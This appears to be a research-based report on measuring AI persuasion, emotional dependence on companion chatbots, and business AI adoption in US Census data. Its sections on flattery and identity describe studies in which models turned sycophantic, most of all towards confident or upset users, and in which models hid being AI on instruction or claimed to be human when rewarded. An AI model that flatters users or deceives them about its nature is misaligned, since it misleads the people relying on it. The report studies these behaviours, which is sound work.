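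An American study had a similar result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and randomly gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but not substantively more than those who used Google.

### Objections to the experiments

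The participants were paid volunteers, and the *Science* sample did not represent the UK population. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the data to match the census on age, sex and education, and their main results hardly changed. They also cite earlier work in which political messages that did well with paid online participants also did well with representative samples. This is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the exact number of points.

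Paid volunteers might also say what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up after five to ten months is reasonable evidence against this, since someone who was only being polite would have little reason to keep it up for that long. The petitions are also evidence against it, because people had to give their real names.

The AISI experiments all took place in one country. Evidence from other countries is encouraging, but it comes from studies with different designs. According to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (2025), a companion paper in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues tested how AI conversations affected voters' preferences in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. AISI's voter study is more open to the objection that its results may not generalise, because it covers a single election and only four topics. AISI acknowledged this, and added that the patterns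 could change with each new model release.

The most serious objection is that voters may give a chatbot less attention than the participants did. Participants in the *Science* experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most stayed. But they had already set time aside for a paid survey, unlike a voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot while waiting for a bus. The researchers raise this problem in all three persuasion papers but cannot answer it with their own data.

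### From the experiment to a population

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a campaign launches a persuasive chatbot ten months before a referendum, and consider 1,000 voters.

This example assumes that 130 of 1,000 people come across the chatbot. The 13% comes from AISI's survey, which counted people who had taken their own political questions to a chatbot. A campaign's chatbot would probably reach fewer.

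**Attention.** Say that one in ten of those 130 stays for a full conversation, which makes 13 people. This figure is invented.

**Effect and decay.** Each of the 13 moves by 12.9 points on average, of which 1.9 are left on polling day.

Spread over all 1,000 voters, the effect is 13 × 12.9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.17 points, on the day of the conversation. By polling day it is 0.02 points, roughly one five-hundredth of what the experiment found. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

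| Share of exposed voters who stay | Conversation just before the vote | Conversation ten months before |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.17 points | 0.02 points |
| Half | 0.84 points | 0.12 points |

Timing changes the estimate about sevenfold and attention about fivefold, while the best prompt in the *Science* study was only 27% more persuasive than the basic one. The example assumes a single conversation. Repeated conversations might renew the effect before it faded, and rival campaigns with their own chatbots might cancel it out. Persuading people to act is different, because a signature does not fade. If the same 13 people per 1,000 voters had talked to a chatbot about a petition, the 19.7-point effect would mean two or three extra signatures, or about 2,600 per million voters.

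Experiments can measure how much a chatbot persuades people and, if the researchers go back to the participants, how quickly the effect fades. They cannot measure how many people would encounter the chatbot outside the study or how much attention they would give it, because the researchers choose who uses it and pay them for their time. Measuring those requires monitoring in the field, through surveys, usage records or reports from people whom a campaign has contacted.

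AISI found that use of AI to research political issues was rising, so the 13% from 2024 may now be too low. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations and found that practical tasks (looking for information, writing and working with documents) made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. The subjects included taxes, courts and state services as well as parties. Someone who wants help with a letter to the tax office counts as using AI for politics, even though nobody is trying to change their vote. Counts of political use are therefore a poor measure of how many people encounter a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

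There is very little evidence on how widely AI is used to persuade people. In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but they do not say how many people are involved. AI companies' usage records would show some of this activity, but not campaigns that run open-weight models on their own machines.

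## Measuring emotional dependence on AI

Emotional dependence on AI takes weeks or months to develop, mostly in private, whereas a persuasion experiment can finish in ten minutes. AISI has studied dependence through a survey, two trials of about a month each, and an analysis of what people post online when their AI companion stops working.

The survey gave the headline figures. In the Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI wrote that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. (The summary at the front of the same report has "over a third", which is slightly too high.)

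The question combined all three purposes and asked how often people used AI for them, on a seven-point scale from "every day" to "never". A follow-up question on products covered general-purpose assistants, dedicated companions, chatbots inside apps and games, and voice assistants such as Alexa. Of the people who reported any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5%, or less than 2% of the whole sample, had used a dedicated companion. Because the first question was so broad, the 33% could include both someone who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a sister and someone who talks to a virtual girlfriend every night.

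The researchers recruited the sample through Prolific and matched it to the census on age, gender and race. But the survey was also the sign-up questionnaire for a month of paid daily conversations with an AI system. People who dislike chatbots had little reason to sign up, so the true figures for the UK are probably lower. The 4% who used AI this way every day were about 80 people.

The study of online posts looked at a Reddit community of about 2.5 million members for users of Character.AI, a popular companion app. The community normally gets about 33 posts an hour, but the rate rose more than thirtyfold during one outage in June 2025. Many people described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support. The posts show that outages badly affect some users, but not how many. People who did something else instead did not post, and when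 any popular service goes down, users go to Reddit to ask whether it is down for everyone.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The two trials are the best evidence that any government body has published on the subject. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to vary how much a chatbot tries to befriend its user while keeping everything else the same. They defined "relationship-seeking" as jokes, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience, and a growing show of interest in the user.

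They did this by altering the model itself, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of giving it instructions. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and adding another list, called a *steering vector*, to these numbers changes how the model writes. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, where one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, before adding it. The model was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The trials used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

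Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can talk a model out of them. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 1,996 people for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions. They also randomised whether people talked about their own feelings and lives or about UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A second trial, with 1,506 people, had only one session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

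These are the average differences between the two warm versions and the two cold ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was | no clear difference |
| Feeling that it understood them | 10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
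| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this gap among chatbot users. People enjoyed the warm chatbots less as the weeks passed and grew to like the cold ones a little more, but those with warm chatbots still ended the month more attached and keener on AI companionship than the others. Gausen (2025), a member of AISI's team, summarised the finding in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, saying that people sought more AI companionship "even as they were enjoying it less".

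The difference between warm and cold chatbots is well supported because participants were randomly assigned to them. The evidence that wanting rose over time is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and Kirk and colleagues found that the final week drove the increase. Participants were then about to lose their chatbot, but also a daily task that paid £12 an hour. The warm chatbots raised sadness slightly faster than the cold ones, and the loss of pay cannot explain that difference.

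Because people can say they are sad without meaning much by it, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Some 44% said goodbye, about twice the rate among people who had used a chatbot only once. Warm chatbots did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because the coldest version also got a surprising number. The trial's only measure of behaviour therefore supports the effect of a month's exposure better than the effect of warmth.

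### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) scored higher than all the others, including the warmest, on attachment, engagement, demand for future companionship and the sense that the chatbot was more of a friend than a tool.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. People enjoy a chatbot that jokes and asks how their job interview went, but one that claims to have had its own heart broken may put them off. The trial did not test this explanation. An earlier study does make it unlikely that incoherence was the cause instead, since its 297 participants found the warmest version about as coherent as the others. With only five versions tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

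The position of the peak matters because commercial models seem to be moving towards it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28. A regulator who looked only for extreme behaviour, such as a chatbot declaring its love, would pass models closer to the point of greatest attachment.

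Developers might also make chatbots too warm without intending to. They often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and warm chatbots have their biggest advantage in the first conversation. A model that learned perfectly from those ratings would be aligned with what its developer asked for but still be warmer than its users prefer a month later.

Steering the model towards warmth also made it more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose steadily from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though these two settings are more extreme than any used in the trials. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of flattery, and a developer who wanted to reduce attachment would not know which to change.

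### No lasting benefit, and little sign of harm

Talking to a warm chatbot temporarily improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one, but the improvement shrank over the month. Participants also answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact before and after the trial. Warm and cold chatbots produced similar results. The plausible range for the difference in emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out any sizeable average effect in either direction.

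The subject of the conversations made more difference than the chatbot's manner. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of a typical population to about the 48th. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group improved while the other group stayed the same, so Kirk and colleagues describe the difference as a missed opportunity rather than harm. However, people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, which weakens this comparison.

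The trial lasted only a month, and most participants were not struggling at the start. A chatbot might help a housebound widower even if it does nothing for the average volunteer. The trial also tested a general-purpose model, so its results do not apply to systems that clinicians designed as therapy.

The researchers also tried to find individuals at risk. They plotted each person's liking and wanting over the four weeks and counted those whose liking fell while their wanting rose, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. It appeared in 23% of participants. Warmth made it more common, and they expressed the increase as a *number needed to harm*, a figure from epidemiology:

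number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a rise of about 4 percentage points. For every 11 people given both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, instead of a cold chatbot and policy debates, one more showed it, a rise of about 9 points.

The 23% does not measure how many users are becoming dependent. The method uses only the direction of the two trends, so it counts someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly the same as someone in real difficulty. The pattern was also common among people who debated policy with a cold chatbot, where dependence is hard to imagine. The differences between groups are more informative than the total.

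### What makes dependence hard to count

Kirk and colleagues fixed how much people used the chatbot in the trial, so they could not observe whether anyone would use it excessively or try to cut back and fail. They measured attachment and stated desire, which are components of dependence.

Outside a trial, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and lonely people have more reason to look for a companion. A survey would therefore find more loneliness among daily users even if chatbots had no effect on it or reduced it slightly. Heavy use is also not harmful in itself. A person who talks to an AI system for an hour a day may be practising Spanish, or may be managing a bad year better than they otherwise would.

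Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether AI companionship precedes loneliness or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to examine both directions. But the order of events does not prove cause, since a divorce could lead to both loneliness and the use of a companion app. A randomised trial avoids this problem, which is the main reason to fund one.

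Trials can miss rare harms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, AISI's four-week trial would have included three such people, spread over five versions of the chatbot, which is too few for any average to show what happened to them. The researchers also rightly gave participants a button for reporting harm, monitored their welfare and offered them advice at the end, and the worst outcomes are unlikely to occur in a trial that protects people this well.

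OpenAI's figure and AISI's figures are so far apart mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | Among whom | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | UK adults who signed up for AISI's trial | Any use for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in a year |
| 4% | The same people | Such use every day |
| 23% | People in the four-week trial | Enjoyment falling while sadness at parting rose |
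| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in one week | Signs of heightened attachment, by OpenAI's estimate |

The 0.15% figure is the closest of the four to measuring actual dependence, and it amounts to 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. It is very sensitive to error. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. If it missed people who are attached but do not say so in their messages, the true number would be higher. Outsiders cannot tell whether the figure is too high or too low without access to the conversations. The estimate covers one company and one week at a time, and it leaves out companion apps, which are designed for emotional attachment.

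### Testing the models for flattery and honesty about being AI

Following 2,000 people for a month is slow and expensive. Gausen described cheaper methods, including testing whether a model refuses to manipulate people, simulating conversations and analyzing chat logs. Automated tests are the most common because researchers can repeat them on every new model. But influence also depends on the user, the setting and the length of the relationship, so she argued that trials with people remain the best way to measure the effect.

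AISI published two automated tests in 2026 that bear on dependence. The first, *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, April 2026), examined whether the way people phrase things brings out sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes/no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical matters, then rewrote each one in ten ways as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. For example, "Is it a good idea to cut off a friend?" might become "I'm certain it's a good idea to cut off a friend."

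Two AI systems scored answers from three other models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) for sycophancy. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the paper, reports almost no sycophancy in replies to questions, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The models agreed more when the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

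This is relevant to dependence because upset people tend to make statements, and somebody who writes "I'm convinced nobody cares about me" needs something other than agreement. Reassuringly, scores were lower for mental health and medical topics, and GPT-4o was clearly worse than the two newer models. The 24-point gap makes the results look more solid than they are, because the choice of AI grader affected scores much more than the topic did, and every test used a single artificial message rather than a conversation.

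Anthropic found a similar problem in real conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage from the company's 2026 analysis that Simon Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. This analysis is closer to monitoring effects than AISI's test is, but it still measures what Claude wrote, not what people did afterwards.

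The second test, in June, examined whether AI systems admit to being AI. For *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues first asked 784 participants from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a person in situations such as a customer service call or a dating site. They collected 3,152 replies in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked whether the other party was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe in the hope that a chatbot would provide one.

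The researchers then put these questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. When users asked directly, the text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. AISI's *RealityTest* summary reports rates of 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for the later GPT-5.1. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so a test that used only "Are you an AI?" would have been misleading. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% for every model.

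Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found the same obedience in a separate test. All eight models hid their identity when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. Better alignment with the operator would not stop models from hiding their identity on instruction, since the operator wants it hidden.

Disclosing that a system is AI matters a great deal for fraud, but it is less closely linked to dependence, because most people who use a companion app know that it is software. Participants in AISI's trial knew this too and still became attached. Gausen and colleagues include companion apps among their scenarios because they argue that a user's awareness can fade, and the trial offers some support for this. After a month, belief that AI systems are conscious was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who used a warm chatbot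 than among those who used a cold one, although most participants still did not believe this.

### Making companies answer

AISI relies on volunteers and on models it can obtain. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to provide information for a study without having an enforcement case against them. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) used this Section 6(b) power on seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

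The orders concentrate on children and teenagers. They ask how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they enforce age limits, and how they "measure, test, and monitor" for harm before and after release. Commissioner Holyoak had pushed for the study and wanted it to cover effects on young people's relationships, mental health and wellbeing.

How much the FTC can learn about those effects depends on what the companies have already measured. The FTC can obtain a survey that a company has run of its teenage users, but if the company never studied the effects, the orders will establish little beyond that. The list also has gaps, including Replika, one of the best-known companion apps.

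The companies began to respond in November 2025, as Hughes (2025), in *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*, reported. None of their data had reached the public by the following June, when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he expected to release a report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. Such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he had kept the number of companies small because he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed shape. That is a reasonable worry, given how differently GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 behaved in AISI's disclosure test. (The subpoenas that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 belong to a different matter, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.)

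By June 2026, more than 35 US states had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and families had brought at least 20 wrongful death cases. Ferguson told MLex that anecdotes and high-profile incidents were driving the debate, and that he hoped the study would provide evidence. These state measures come close to the hasty lawmaking that Whittlestone and Clark warned of in 2021.

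China has proposed making AI companies monitor their users' emotional dependence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when they found signs of addiction. Services had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Larger services also had to submit safety assessments to provincial regulators, including how many users they had and how long people used the service.

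The FTC's study is a one-time look at seven companies, while the Chinese draft would create a continuing duty for a whole industry. The draft would require companies to watch their users' emotional states closely, a serious intrusion on privacy even if the purpose is good. It would also leave the hardest step, deciding who counts as dependent, to companies that earn money from frequent use. In both cases, officials get the information first. So far the public has learned more from AISI, which cannot compel anyone but published its methods, questions and results.

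Company records could show signs of dependence that no survey or trial has captured. For example, someone who deletes a companion app and reinstalls it two days later, four times in two months, is finding it hard to stop. The topics the FTC listed when it announced its orders do not specifically include such records.

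## The US Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks more than a million businesses a year about AI and produces a new adoption rate every two weeks. Participation is voluntary. The first rate, in September 2023, was 3.7%, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The rate for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 was 25.0%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau changed the question twice between those dates, so the two rates do not show that adoption rose sevenfold.

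### How the survey works

Every year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. The panels take turns, and the Bureau invites each one to fill in an online form every twelve weeks. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample includes employers of every size but excludes farms, railways, religious organisations, government bodies and self-employed people with no employees.

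The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Respondents can answer yes, no or "do not know". The form has 24 questions and takes about nine minutes, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), so few respondents are likely to ask colleagues how they use AI.

Most businesses do not reply to the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% when the Bureau added extra AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau compensates by giving more weight to the replies it gets. If it invited 1,000 small shops in Ohio and 100 replied, each reply would count for about ten shops. This works if the shops that replied are about as likely to use AI as those that did not. If owners who like new technology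 are more likely to fill in online forms, the published rate of AI use is too high, and weighting by state, industry and size will not fix it.

The sample is also slightly out of date, because the businesses invited in late 2025 came from a register for 2023 and newer firms were left out. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that younger firms use AI more. Leaving out the newest firms therefore probably lowers the survey's estimate of AI use a little.

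The two-week figures fluctuate, partly because each comes from a different panel. The AI use rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026, then returned to 18.9% a month later. Analysts often average six surveys, which together cover the full sample.

### Three versions of one question

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It wanted to count substantial use and exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its adverts could truthfully have answered no, because it did not use AI to make its bread. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which covers the bakery's use of AI for adverts.

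The rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to EIG, a US think tank. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for about six weeks in between, so some of the increase could be real growth. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, puts growth over the previous year at 3.9 percentage points, which is less than half a point in six weeks. The change in wording therefore accounts for almost all of the 7.3-point jump.

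The effect of changing the question differed by industry. In professional services, which include law and accounting, the reported rate of AI use rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, from under 5% to about 12%. Law firms produce documents as part of their service, so the old question already captured much of their AI use. Manufacturers seem to use AI more in the office than on the production line.

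The second change came after a presidential order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". From 19 October 2026, the Bureau asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The adoption rate hardly changed: it was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

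The new wording may have had more effect on the share of respondents who answered "do not know". That share was 10% to 11% in late 2025 and 13.9% after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which noted that nobody had established a link between the renaming and the rise. These answers lower the adoption rate, because the Bureau divides the yes answers by all answers. If 25% of firms say yes and 14% don't know, the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is 29%. The wording that Willison quotes also has a new list of examples, including marketing, coding and customer service, which could prompt more firms to say yes and partly offset any drop in the adoption rate caused by the renaming.

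### Five figures for one economy

At the end of 2025, estimates of the AI adoption rate in the United States differed widely. Allen's note compares three surveys, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* adds a second figure from the Census data.

| Rate | What it counts | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Someone at the firm |
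| 32% | The same, with each firm weighted by its number of workers | Someone at the firm |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers |
| 54% | Share of workers whose firm uses large language models | Senior executives |
| 78% | Share of workers whose firm uses any of seven AI technologies | Senior executives |

The gap between the first two is arithmetic. Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers, with 4 workers at each of 95 small firms and 124 at each of 5 large ones. Sixteen of the small firms and two of the large ones use AI.

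Share of firms using AI = (16 + 2) ÷ 100 = 18%

Share of workers employed by those firms = (16 × 4 + 2 × 124) ÷ 1,000 = 31%

The two large firms in this example are 2% of all firms but employ a quarter of all workers. Employment is even more concentrated in the real economy, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms and employ 56% of workers. These firms also use AI much more often than small firms do. The percentage of firms that use AI is the one to use for questions about businesses, such as how many might need advice on AI, while the percentage of workers employed by those firms is better for questions about workers.

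Weighting cannot explain the 41%. If everyone who used AI at work had an employer that reported using it, at most 32% of workers could be using AI, and the share would normally be lower because some people at those firms don't use it. Timing explains some of the difference. The workers answered the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which has no time limit, while the Census question covers two weeks. But 35% of workers had used it in the previous week alone, which is still more than 32%.

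Some people must therefore use AI at firms that did not report using it. When the Census Bureau asked separately whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, or 41% weighted by employment, so some firms have staff who use AI although the firm has not adopted it for any business function. The 41% matches the figure from the survey of workers by coincidence, because it counts everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI. The two surveys would agree only if every worker at those firms used AI. An office manager who fills in the form for a whole company probably does not know about all of its staff's AI use.

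The highest figures for business AI use come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which received 1,032 responses from executives in November 2025. The survey counts seven technologies as AI, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with a sorting robot counts as using AI. Counting only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lowers the rate of AI use from 78% to 54%.

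Allen thought the mix of firms in each sample and the weighting probably explained most of the difference between this survey and the Census one. The employment-weighted Census figure, which the Bureau's researchers published after Allen's note, suggests they explain less than that. Weighting by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Most of the remaining 46 must come from what counts as AI, who answers, and which firms agree to take part. Executives may know more about their firm's technology than whoever answers the Census survey, but they may also feel pressure to say the firm uses AI.

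Allen recommends using the Census survey to measure the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the workers' survey to measure the share of people who use generative AI at work. The executives' survey is useful as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical of American employers. Payment data also miss the use of free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

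### Functions, tasks and headcount

The AI supplement, a set of extra questions asked in winter 2025–26, drew about 117,000 responses. Businesses that used AI selected the functions they used it for from a list of 15. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and 57% of these businesses used AI in three functions or fewer. Much of this use falls outside "producing goods or services", which helps explain the jump in November.

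Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, and about half for finding information. According to Tabarrok, 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, 15% had trained existing staff, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

The supplement also included a question on how AI had affected the firm's total employment in the last six months. The Bureau had asked this two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI:

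| Effect on total employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These figures are shares of the firms that use AI, which made up 18% of all firms in the second winter. About 4 in every 1,000 firms therefore reported that AI had reduced their headcount. The results are similar when Tabarrok weights them by employment.

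AI took over tasks more often than it changed headcount. About 10% of AI-using firms said AI performed a task an employee used to do, and 44% said it supplemented an employee's work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users rely on AI only to augment tasks, which is compatible with these figures if the 66% excludes firms that reported no effect on tasks. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that about 27% of AI-using firms in the first supplement had replaced worker tasks. The 27% and 10% shares may have different bases, so the difference does not prove a decline.

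About a tenth of AI adopters, or roughly 2% of all firms, reported that AI had replaced tasks. Among these firms, the share saying it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share saying a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%.

The headcount question records the direction of change but not its size, so a firm that lost one post counts the same as one that lost a thousand. The answers also depend on the respondent's judgement of the cause. If a travel agency that uses no AI shrinks because its customers now plan their holidays with a chatbot, its losses do not appear in this table.

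In the supplement, firms that had put AI into more functions, or had invested more in changing how they operate, were more likely to report employment decreases. After accounting for those two factors, the use of AI in workers' tasks had no significant link to decreases. Reorganising a firm around AI may therefore affect jobs more than giving staff a chatbot does. But this is a correlation, and a company already cutting costs may buy software and reduce staff at the same time.

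### The latest rates by size and sector

Willison calculated six-survey averages by firm size from the Bureau's release of 22 October 2026, the last with the old name for AI:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest firms report the highest rates of AI use, but the survey question favours them. A company of 5,000 people can answer yes if a single department uses AI, while a four-person plumbing business can do so only if one of those four people uses it. The smallest firms nevertheless report slightly higher rates of use than those with 5 to 19 employees.

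The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives sector figures up to 3 May 2026, when the national rate of business AI use was 19.8%. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. The rate in health care and social assistance had reached 27.6% by early October, but Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

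The UK and the European Union also survey business AI use. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 23% of businesses were using some form of AI in late September 2025, up from 9% two years earlier. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the share at 20% in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, but it surveys only enterprises with at least ten employees, while about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three economies because each office asks a different question of a different set of firms.

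### How well firms predict their own use

The survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives governments some warning of changes in AI use if firms can predict their own behaviour. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compared the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. The gap averaged less than 2 percentage points, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but it varied greatly between industries.

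Firms at first overestimated how quickly AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, according to the trade news site TechInformed, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded their forecasts for a while. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were close. Slightly more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and a little over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

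That forecast was good, but it was also easy to make, because about 18% of firms were already using AI in late 2025 and most of them presumably expected to continue. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by only about three percentage points. Firms in professional services and finance, where AI was spreading fastest, still underestimated its growth. Nationally, no more than 23% of firms in any survey between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to use AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October.

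Matching totals can also hide many individual mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 100 firms expect to use AI, and that 12 of those 20 and 9 of the other 80 end up using it. The total of 21 is close to the 20 forecast, but 17 firms were wrong. The Bureau surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks for a year, so it could compare each firm's forecast with its later AI use.

Forecasts of AI's effects have much less of a track record. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% on average over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

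### What an adoption rate leaves out

The Census survey counts a firm as using AI whether it used a chatbot once in two weeks or runs its whole customer service on AI. Other surveys suggest that most use is light. In a November 2025 survey, 12% of US workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, less than a third of those who had used it for work at all. Executives in a four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If 90% of firms used AI, the Census survey's adoption rate could rise by at most 10 percentage points, however much more work firms gave to AI.

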